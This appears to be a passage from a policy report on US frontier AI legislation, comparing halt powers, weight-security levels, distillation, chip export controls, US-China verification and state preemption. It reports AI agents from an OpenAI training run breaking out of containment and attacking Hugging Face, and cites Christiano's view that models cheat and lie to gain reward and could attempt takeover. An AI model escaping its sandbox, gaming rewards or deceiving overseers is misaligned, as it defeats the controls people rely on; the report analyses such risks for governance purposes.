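| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No limit | Until the imminent danger has passed |
| Restart test | Criteria in the order, or no imminent risk | None | No imminent danger |
| Appeal | Hearing in the department, then a court after the final order | Reconsideration, and a federal appeals court within 60 days | A court, which can suspend the order |

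The cap on self-improvement is the newest and least developed part of California's plan. The Governor of California describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor "without human input". If a statute used that definition, a company could avoid the cap by keeping one person nominally involved. The report also recommends that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Disclosure would be more useful than the cap at first, because regulators can't set a sensible limit until they know how much automation there is.

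None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If enacted, the federal FRONTIER Act would displace new state duties on disclosure, auditing and incident reports, but it doesn't list shutdown orders among them. California might keep the power to stop a model but lose the audits and reports it would use to decide when to do so.

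A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the most advanced AI development, with no triggering condition for the pause. A summary quoted by WLRN defines superintelligence to include systems capable of dominating humans, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". A regulator couldn't safely test for that ability by letting a model try, so it would have to rely on indirect signs. Casar said at a Politico event that he wanted the pause so that Congress could set up a federal safety agency. Ending the pause when the agency opens would provide a clear end date, but it wouldn't show that the models had become safe.

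### Would any of them have allowed a halt in September?

The incident of 20 September is a useful test because it was a warning sign without known serious harm. The FRONTIER Act covers training, so the Secretary could have acted at the right stage, but it is unclear whether there was an imminent catastrophic risk. One agent's contact with an outside AI service is far less serious than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could have cited the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier and the Critical cyber rating that OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra. The Act defines "imminent" as "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. Read literally, this lets the Secretary act whenever such a risk exists today, and a provisional order would probably have been possible. However, a judge who gave "imminent" its ordinary meaning would probably have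 struck down a final order.

Anthropic's draft would probably not have allowed a halt. The Commerce Department would have had to show a judge a near-term catastrophic risk, and the incident happened during training, which may not count as release or use.

The Kill Switch Act fits the behaviour better, because getting around a restriction without permission could count as loss of control even if nobody is hurt. It's also not obvious that training counts as the "structured testing" that the bill excludes. But the bill covers companies that sell access to their technology, and it's unclear whether it also covers models those companies are still training. The bill should specify this, since OpenAI could have contested the question in court for longer than the pause lasted.

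California's proposal would cover the behaviour if officials had compelling evidence of a serious risk of losing control. But OpenAI had already stopped the run, so officials would have had no refusal to act on. Waiting for a refusal is reasonable on the first day, because the company can stop its own system faster than an official can write an order, though it would also have left OpenAI free to restart the next morning. The Sanders–Casar pause would have covered the run if it counted as the most advanced development, whether or not anything went wrong.

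None of these texts clearly provides for an early warning. Drafters could fill the gap with a narrower power to pause individual runs. If an agent escaped containment, the developer would have to stop the affected run for ten days, and could resume once an independent evaluator confirmed that the cause had been found and that the fix worked. OpenAI has already stopped a run voluntarily, so the added burden would mostly be the independent check.

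### The case for pacing, and the case against

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a general slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that companies take in outside evaluators and coordinate with each other on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate. WLRN reported that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him.

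Paul Christiano, who led safety work at CAISI until 2026 and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, makes a more detailed case, speaking only for himself. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that training rewards models for high scores, and that they increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for full control. If companies built AI as fast as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about one in two. He would therefore slow down now, until companies and governments have the security and risk management they would need to slow down sharply later.

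The one-in-two figure is a personal judgment that can't be checked against data. His point about brakes doesn't depend on it, because a government that can't measure automated research or verify a halt today won't be able to do so during a crisis.

President Trump questioned the motives behind the essay, asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He called the claim that AI would take over a "hoax", and David Sacks used the same word about predictions of extinction. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes a related suspicion, that the companies want relief from a spending race that none of them can win. Such suspicion is a good reason to be wary of a pace that the companies agree on among themselves, which could also break antitrust law. It is a weaker objection to a statutory halt, because a regulator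 would apply the trigger and the companies would not choose the timing.

Vice President Vance advised, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop". Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta's delay and the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are evidence that companies will sometimes stop without a law. But Anthropic's change of policy in February shows that a promise to stop can weaken when a competitor is close behind.

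Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee reviewing the FRONTIER Act, called it "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit America and expect China to follow. This objection is much stronger against an open-ended pause than against a ten-day stop for one training run. A short stop would set the United States back little, and a model that its developer can't control is of doubtful use in competing with China.

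The Breakthrough Journal article, which disclaims special expertise in AI, adds that new risks usually resemble old ones and that the remedies are less sweeping than either side believes. It finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but accepts that software can do terrible damage without it. A reader who agrees could still support every trigger discussed here, because none of them depends on a model's volition.

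The main disagreement is over what should happen while the evidence is incomplete. Under a rule with triggers, development continues until a regulator proves that a trigger has been met. Christiano and Wiblin want to reverse that as models approach human ability, so that companies have time to test them. They may be right if research is about to speed up as sharply as they expect, because the proof could then come too late to act on. METR's October estimate gives them some support, but it's too uncertain to justify stopping a whole industry indefinitely. It does justify building the means to stop and requiring the measurements that would show whether a broader slowdown is necessary.

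Congress may be able to pass something that limited. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67, so a strong bill that Trump opposed would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin doubts those votes exist for a real slowdown, but sees signs that they might exist for incident reporting and kill switches. He expects the next large incident to change this quickly, and to bring in angry legislators who know much less about AI. They are likely to pass whatever text is ready. Members have already introduced two federal bills with a halting power, but only the FRONTIER Act specifies how a halt ends.

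## Preventing theft and dealing with foreign competitors

Representative Guthrie objects that China wouldn't follow if the United States limited its developers. If Chinese companies kept developing models while American ones paused, a rival government might end up with the most capable models, and no American evaluator or court could reach them. The objection also applies to rules milder than a halt. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) concede that strict security requirements could slow even rich American developers and help competitors in China that don't face similar requirements.

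The strength of the objection depends on how far ahead the United States is, whether China would keep developing advanced AI, and whether it can copy American models anyway.

### How large the lead is

A lead is easiest to reason about as the number of months the follower needs to match what the leader can do today. If the American lead is six months and China's pace stays the same, a ten-day halt to all American development would use up about an eighteenth of the lead, and a six-month halt would use up all of it.

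Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many months American AI developers are ahead of Chinese ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which found that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That measurement is now old, and it can't be converted into months of lead because the last few points on a test may take longer to gain than all the earlier ones.

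David Sacks has claimed that the gap between American and Chinese AI is closed. The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race* quotes him as saying that a Chinese open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was as good as the models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic. That comparison leaves out any models the American companies were using only internally. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

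### Whether rules would cost the lead

Treasury Secretary Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His argument is reasonable because a rule that delayed American models would also delay the repair of flaws in American software.

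Abiri, a professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that abandoning oversight to win the race makes a country less secure. He says the policy makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, regulation seriously slows innovation, and the lead is worth more to national security than the safeguards given up for it. He rejects all three assumptions. He takes the shrinking gap in the AI Index as a sign that leads don't last. On innovation, he cites a pilot of a voluntary federal risk framework in which 67% of participants said it had streamlined their work, and a study that linked supervised trials of financial technology to a 15% rise in funding. On security, he argues that deregulation leaves cyber attacks unchecked now, makes biological weapons easier to build later, and eventually removes the tools for controlling much more capable systems.

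His evidence on innovation is the weakest part of his argument, because a voluntary framework and some trials in finance are a poor guide to the effects of a law that can suspend a model for 90 days. The shrinking gap also supports his opponents' case, because if capabilities spread that fast, a leader that slows down will soon lose its lead. His point about security is stronger, since a lead doesn't protect against a model that its own developer can't control.

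Abiri and his opponents disagree mainly about how much a lead of a few months matters. If AI systems start to speed up their own development sharply, a six-month lead could grow into a very large one. If they don't, the follower reaches the same point six months later and little has changed. A duty to test or to report incidents takes so little time that a legislator could support it in either case, but a legislator who supports a long unilateral pause is betting that the sharp speed-up won't happen.

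### What is known about theft

Anyone who steals a model's weights immediately catches up with its developer, however far behind they were. This changes the race objection, because a country that races with poor security also helps its rivals, who can steal what it builds. Pausing with poor security is also dangerous, because the thief can keep improving the stolen model while its developer waits.

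The best-documented case involved designs rather than model weights. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had uploaded more than a thousand confidential documents about Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account while building companies in China. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* reports that the uploads began in May 2022 and that Google detected unauthorised uploads in December 2023. During Ding's long trips to China, a colleague scanned his badge so that he seemed to be at work.

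Wiblin goes much further, saying it seems "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies and so has more extensive access to some frontier models than the US government does. He gives no evidence, and there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by a foreign state. The lack of a public case is only mildly reassuring, because a company might not notice a skilled theft and might not announce one it did notice.

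### Security levels for weights

A law that tells developers to "secure" their weights means little until it names the attacker they must keep out. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) offers a scale for this. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to withstand a stronger kind of attacker:

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Approximate scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
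| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

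The differences between security levels matter when drafting a framework. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo pointed out that Google DeepMind's policy at the time planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. A company could have followed that policy fully and still had the model stolen by a criminal gang or one of its own employees. Google DeepMind has since revised the policy, but a company that sets its own security level can also lower it.

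Insiders are hard to stop because they already have authorized access. Nevo recommends background checks, tight limits on who can reach the weights, and equipment that restricts how fast data can leave the servers holding them. A model with 10^12 parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Over a connection that carries a gigabyte a second, an insider could copy it in about 17 minutes. If the equipment allowed only a megabyte a second, copying would take almost 12 days, and monitors would have a fair chance of noticing. The slower connection could still carry roughly 250,000 tokens a second to customers, because text is compact.

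The duty should start with the training run and cover every copy of the model, including backups and copies in rented data centres, because a thief will look for the least protected one. The statute must also say how officials will check compliance. They can easily inspect a list of required controls, but the list will go out of date. A required result, such as keeping out SL4 attackers, stays current, but officials can test it only by having skilled people try to break in. A sensible law would combine a short list of controls with regular government attack exercises.

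### How government could require better security

Mitch and colleagues compared security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They describe four ways to improve security at AI companies and rate each one:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
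| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Approval as a condition of federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

Under the first approach, Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department. A developer would register its model, receive a risk tier and submit a security plan, which officials would review before inspecting the site. The government would also test the developer's security by trying to break in. Penalties would start with requiring a plan to correct the fault and could rise to suspending operations.

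The ratings are the team's judgements, and they express cost as a burden, not in dollars. Mitch and colleagues also concede that companies under the existing regimes publish too little about their security to show which regime works best, and that they spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies. The order of the ratings is still plausible, because only the first approach binds a developer that would rather save the money. Approval for federal use has another weakness, since the government may stop buying from a developer for reasons unrelated to security, as it did with Anthropic in 2026.

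Nevo adds two reasons why companies will underinvest in security if left alone. A company bears only part of the harm when a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't.

### The proposed sprint to Security Level 5

A law could not simply require SL5 today because, according to Nevo, no existing facility or plan can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states. He proposes a national programme, apparently lasting two to three years, to develop the missing tools.

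The NSA would help companies audit their software for weaknesses, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would fund methods for proving mathematically that code does what it should. Other agencies would develop hardware that resists tampering and map the supply chain to find parts that an adversary could alter. Security officials would design staff vetting, with the vetting at nuclear plants as a precedent. Every quarter, the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would test important AI systems by attacking them with undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords.

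The data centres are the most expensive part. The government would first build small pilot sites that could run finished models but not train new ones from scratch, then full-scale facilities costing "tens of billions" of dollars. It would own the buildings, and partnerships with companies would operate them, much as at the national laboratories.

Nevo argues that developing these tools does not in itself slow AI, because it only gives the country the option of using them. Using them would slow AI work, however, because researchers will get less done if they need approval to access the weights or work on computers with no outside connection. The race objection therefore applies to SL5 in practice, though a developer that races ahead without SL5 may have its results stolen. A statute could require SL3 from the start of every covered training run, set a date for SL4, and fund SL5 research now,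 so that the stronger protection exists before a model needs it.

### Copying a model through its outputs

Even perfect protection for a model's weights doesn't stop a competitor from learning from its answers. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on the replies. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) noted that academics routinely distil models from major companies, and that most people consider this legitimate if the academics aren't building a commercial competitor. A ban on distillation would also restrict this academic work.

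In September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the companies hid the source of their requests by using resellers known as "transfer stations", and avoided usage limits by spreading the requests over pools of paid accounts. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called a similar charge in an earlier White House memo "pure slander".

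Distillation is attractive because it is cheap. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, five billion tokens would cost $100,000, a tiny fraction of what it costs to train a frontier model. The agencies dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, which they say ignores the value of the data it obtained through distillation. Just Security adds that the government has a reason to act beyond the companies' losses, because the copied capabilities could reach Chinese military and intelligence systems.

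Companies can distill only the models they can access. If American companies delay a release, Chinese companies that rely on distillation have to wait as well, so the delay shrinks the American lead by less than the race objection assumes. But a halt to training erodes the lead if the existing models stay on sale, because the Chinese companies can keep catching up with models that are no longer improving.

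The agencies recommend stronger identity checks and closer attention to accounts that run day and night. They also suggest that providers secretly send suspected distillers to a weaker model. This could harm honest customers. For example, a hospital whose automated system also runs day and night could get worse answers and never learn why. A statute that encouraged the practice should limit it to cases with strong evidence and give customers a way to challenge mistakes.

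### Chip export controls

Export controls on chips are meant to lengthen the lead by limiting the computing power Chinese developers have for training and experiments. The same law that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June is much better suited to controlling chips, because they are physical objects that cross a border.

American policy in 2026 has mixed sales with restrictions. Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier. He said Chinese companies had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chips, and he thought it was probably many years behind. He was defending his government's policy, and the small number of orders could also mean that the controls have pushed China towards self-sufficiency in chips.

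Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. The Commerce Department's past opinions had treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules, so on 16 November it issued a rule that controls the chips according to what the data centre does with them. Anyone who knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power now needs a licence, wherever the data centre is. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their use changes. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies.

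The threshold equals the power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that:

750 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second.

At that speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in Anthropic's proposal and the EU's law, would take almost 13 months. A run of 10^26 would take more than ten years. So the limit is low enough to prevent frontier training at any one site. The rule adds together data centres that share work, but a company might still rent several separate ones to run smaller experiments or finished models.

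Enforcement has been weaker. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to a scheme to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, which could reach 10^25 FLOP in about eight weeks if they all ran in one place. American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

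*US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) noted that the new rule followed reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that House Democrats have asked for records of the chip-diversion investigation. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it is too early to tell how well it works. It relies heavily on foreign data centres to find out who really owns their customers, which a determined buyer will try to hide.

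### What a reciprocal slowdown would need

The race objection is much weaker if China slows down too, but there is little sign that it would do so alone. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who describes China's AI rules as "strategically lenient" to avoid holding back its companies. But China also has reasons to fear an escaped agent or an AI-assisted epidemic, and its companies are not known to be better protected against American theft than American companies are against Chinese theft.

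The two governments would first have to agree on a limit that each can check. They could roughly check a cap on the computing power used in a single training run, because large runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, but they could not check a ban on "dangerous models." The cap would have to include reinforcement learning, and negotiators would need a separate rule for automated research, which developers can spread over many small experiments.

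*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors might verify such a cap. Chips would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights they were working on. The developer would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check these against the fingerprints on a random sample of chips. Governments would also track chip sales so nobody could secretly stockpile them. The fingerprints let a developer prove what it did while revealing much less of the model, which matters when the inspectors may work for a rival.

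The sample can be quite small. If a cheater uses 1% of its declared chips for a forbidden run, the chance that inspectors find at least one after checking 300 at random is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

This assumes that the fingerprints are hard to forge and that the chips are on the list. The Hao Global case suggests that hidden chips are the greater problem. Its 5,300 chips would draw perhaps 7 megawatts, which could easily go unnoticed among ordinary industrial sites. Export controls and verification therefore both depend on knowing where chips go.

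Inspections only have to catch cheating in time. Suppose China breaks the agreement and the United States takes three months to find out and another month to restart its own work. With a six-month lead, it would still be ahead. In general, the leader can afford to join if

lead > time to detect cheating + time to respond.

Theft of model weights can reduce the left side to nearly zero, so better security for weights makes an agreement safer to sign. A freeze is less attractive to the follower because it would keep the follower behind. China would probably want something in return, such as access to better chips. Wiblin argues that stricter export controls would strengthen the American position in treaty negotiations.

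Someone also has to run the inspections. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to oversee AI projects above a certain capability or amount of computing power. The nuclear agency can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto any punishment of themselves there. The penalties in an AI agreement would therefore have to take effect without a vote. For example, if one side did not allow an inspection within ten days, it could lose its chip licences and the other side could stop observing its own limits.

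### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have agreed to far less. They held a first discussion of AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. The statements from both governments quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not limit development or define an incident.

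Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Afterwards, he instead announced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included it. The understanding would limit how armies use AI but does not restrict developers. No public account appears to show that the dialogue held a formal session in November or that the incident channel is working.

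The prospects for further agreement are poor. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

An incident channel would still be worth having. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would need to hear quickly that it was an accident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for telling each other. The United States has no federal reporting rule of this kind. In a case like the Hugging Face attack, American officials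 would have had nothing to tell Beijing until OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

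## Putting the parts in working order and checking a draft

Most parts of a framework depend on other parts. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing, for example, is of little use until American companies have to report incidents at home. Testers need a method, auditors need a standard to audit against, and an official who orders a halt needs engineers and lawyers who can defend the order in court. Congress can enact all the duties at once, but getting the people and methods in place will take longer.

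In annotations for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan calls OpenAI's blueprint a list of obligations that is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". The same is true of most of the federal proposals. A drafter has to state the order of the steps, the prerequisites for each, and what happens when a step is late.

### What can start early

Khan thinks published safety frameworks and reports could start soonest, because Congress can copy their contents from California's SB 53, the EU's code of practice and the companies' existing documents. A ban on federal agencies using untested models needs no new legal power, since the government controls its own purchases, but it needs a test that everyone recognises. Qualified auditors will take years to train. OpenAI mentions grants for them as a supporting measure, and Khan would move that work close to the start.

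Authorising the agency in law comes before nearly everything else. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted that Congress has never formally authorised CAISI. An administration could therefore close it without asking Congress. Something similar happened to the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major computer intrusions under an executive order. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025, in the middle of an investigation.

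The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have made CAISI permanent and authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must still appropriate the money separately. The FRONTIER Act appropriates no money for its new Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint without a Senate vote.

A rough calculation shows how far $100 million would go. If half of it paid for staff, at an assumed full cost of $400,000 each, CAISI could employ

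$50 million ÷ $400,000 = 125 people.

Placing resident examiners at twelve companies would take 120 to 144 people at the staffing levels Americans for Responsible Innovation imagines, leaving almost nobody to test models. At that budget, a drafter has to choose between resident examiners and testing. Testing should probably come first because several other duties depend on its methods.

Khan worries more that CAISI would have to do too many new things at once. OpenAI wants it to evaluate models, write standards, certify assessors, coordinate with other agencies and invent measures of recursive self-improvement, and all of this needs the same few experts. CAISI's staff would also need security clearances and a way to receive secret data on weapons from other agencies. Khan thinks sharing that data could be harder than collecting it.

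### When state law should give way

The most dangerous sequencing mistake is to preempt state law before the federal rules work. Preemption can be written in one sentence and take effect immediately, while the federal duties that replace state law may take years to set up.

Suppose a bill gives the Commerce Department six months to write audit rules and six more to license auditors, who then need another six for their first reviews. The first federal audits arrive in month 18. If the bill ends state audits in month 12, nobody audits the developers for six months. If the rules are four months late, the federal audits slip to month 22, but state audits still end in month 12, so the gap grows to ten months.

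The June draft limited preemption to three years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). If that period starts at enactment and the federal system takes two years to build, states lose their powers two years before a replacement is working and regain them a year after. A letter from 203 state lawmakers, reported by Broadband Breakfast, opposed the three-year freeze. One signer, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The letter also predicted that the industry would use the freeze in court against state laws.

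A better rule would preempt state law only once the federal regime is working. Americans for Responsible Innovation would leave states their full authority until Congress "enacts and implements" a strong framework. The statute would have to define "implements" by facts that anyone can check. For example, it might preempt state incident reporting once the federal office had received and processed reports for 90 days, and state audits once every covered developer had completed a federal audit.

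Somebody then has to declare that those facts exist. A Commerce Secretary who dislikes state regulation might declare it too early. The Government Accountability Office is more independent, but it answers to Congress, and the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that the Office's head can't exercise executive power. The Secretary could therefore make the declaration, the Office could publish its own count, and any state could challenge the declaration in court.

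The FRONTIER Act also doesn't say what happens if a court strikes down part of it. The transparency duties are a likely target, because the First Amendment limits what the government can make companies publish. If a court struck down those duties but left preemption in place, neither the federal government nor the states could require the reports. An ordinary severability clause would make this outcome more likely, since its purpose is to keep the rest of a law in force when a court strikes down one part. The drafter needs a clause that links each federal duty to the preemption of the matching state duty, so that neither remains in effect without the other.

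An AI statute also needs a fallback for missed deadlines. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste. If the agency was late, a ban on putting untreated waste in landfills would apply automatically. An AI statute could similarly make SB 53's requirements the federal minimum if Commerce misses its deadline for writing new ones. Companies would know the fallback in advance, and neither they nor the agency would gain much from delay.

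Representative Trahan's summary of 19 November replaces the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause with "floor preemption", which leaves more protective state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of November.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is more protective. Suppose federal law requires reports within 72 hours for all models, and a state requires them within 24 hours but only for models on sale. The state rule is faster but covers fewer models. Courts could keep the stricter element of each, but the statute would have to require them to compare duties one by one. A federal floor also wouldn't remove the timing problem, because a state audit that looks weaker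 on paper would give way to a stronger federal audit that nobody could yet carry out.

### A timetable for the first 24 months

The timetable below is this report's own illustration and comes from no bill. It assumes that Congress provides money when it passes the statute.

| Month | What starts | What must exist by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Registration, logging, reports of listed incidents and protection for employees who speak up | A compute threshold, a list of events and an office to receive reports |
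| 3 | Power to stop a named model for ten days, subject to a judge | Lawyers and cleared engineers, some on loan from the NSA and the national laboratories |
| 6 | Published safety frameworks, with full copies for the agency | Minimum contents, taken from SB 53 if the agency is late |
| 9 | Government tests for cyber attack | A published method, a secure site and trained teams |
| 12 | Licensing of outside evaluators | Audit standards and rules on conflicts of interest |
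| 18 | Compulsory outside evaluation | Enough licensed evaluators, or government teams to stand in for them |
| 24 | State reporting and audit duties give way, one function at a time | A completed federal audit of every covered developer |

The power to halt a model comes before the tests because its first trigger would be an observable event, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment, which an official can prove without a benchmark. Measures of loss of control and automated research stay outside the timetable. Developers would only report data on these risks until testers agree on how to measure them.

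The dates between months 6 and 12 are the most doubtful because binding federal rules normally need public notice and comment, which often takes more than a year. Congress could write the first version of each standard into the statute and let the agency revise it through notice and comment. That would give companies something to plan around, although the first version would probably contain mistakes.

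### OpenAI's blueprint and Cantwell's framework

OpenAI's blueprint has three parts. In the first, which the company calls reverse federalism, Congress would write the requirements shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law. These are risk evaluations, published reports, incident reports and security for model weights. The federal law would also require yearly outside audits, which only Illinois has made compulsory so far. The second part would make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI, with faster hiring and a director who reports to a Cabinet-level official. The third is a government-wide resilience programme that would include defences against biological and cyber attack, tighter chip controls and a ban on unevaluated frontier models in government systems.

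OpenAI recognises that order matters. It would require evaluations only "once CAISI has sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", and would preempt state law when the federal framework is "in place". But it doesn't say who decides when CAISI is ready, so the evaluations might never begin. "In place" could mean that the agency is doing its job, or only that the President has signed the bill. Khan adds that OpenAI would displace state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", a phrase that companies and states could argue about in court for years.

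Senator Cantwell's framework is more an outline for legislation than a plan for an institution. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists six principles: enforceable federal standards, continuous testing, transparency with consequences, public-private partnerships, protection for children and workers, and international cooperation led by the United States. NIST would write and regularly update the standards, with separate ones for open-source models. The framework's list of risks is close to OpenAI's but adds agents that escape secure test environments. Cantwell would also require human oversight of AI decisions on jobs, health care and credit, according to MeriTalk, which takes the framework well beyond national security.

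OpenAI would let a developer release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. Cantwell would keep a covered model off the market until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards, and she sets no deadline for the audit. If there were too few evaluators, OpenAI's rule would let untested models through, while Cantwell's would delay safe ones. A limited extension, with government testers in reserve, would avoid both problems in most cases.

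### Five texts against the six questions

| | White House Accord | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's June proposal | FRONTIER Act, July text | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Six companies, by promise | Developers of the "most capable" models, with no number | Over 10^25 FLOP, plus a revenue or research-spending test | Over 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties for larger companies | Developers of "covered models", with no number |
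| What fact triggers the duty? | Training or deploying a frontier model | Mainly public release, or an incident with a deployed model | Six-monthly reports, incidents and listed violations | Training, incidents and, for a halt, imminent catastrophic risk | Release of a covered model, or a serious incident |
| Who measures it, and how? | An internal team and a hired auditor | CAISI and certified assessors, with methods still to come | The developer, then an independent evaluator | Hired auditors and, for the largest firms, licensed evaluators who propose their own methods | Government and independent experts, under future NIST standards |
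| Who decides, and by when? | A board committee, with first dates on 31 December and 31 January | The developer, after a deadline that Congress would set | An agency or a court, as Congress chooses | The Commerce Secretary, with limits of 45 and 90 days on orders | No named official and no deadline |
| What follows a breach? | No stated penalty | "Enforceable consequences", with no amounts | Fines linked to global revenue, or a ban on new deployments | Up to $10 million a day for breaking a suspension order | "Consequences", with no amounts |
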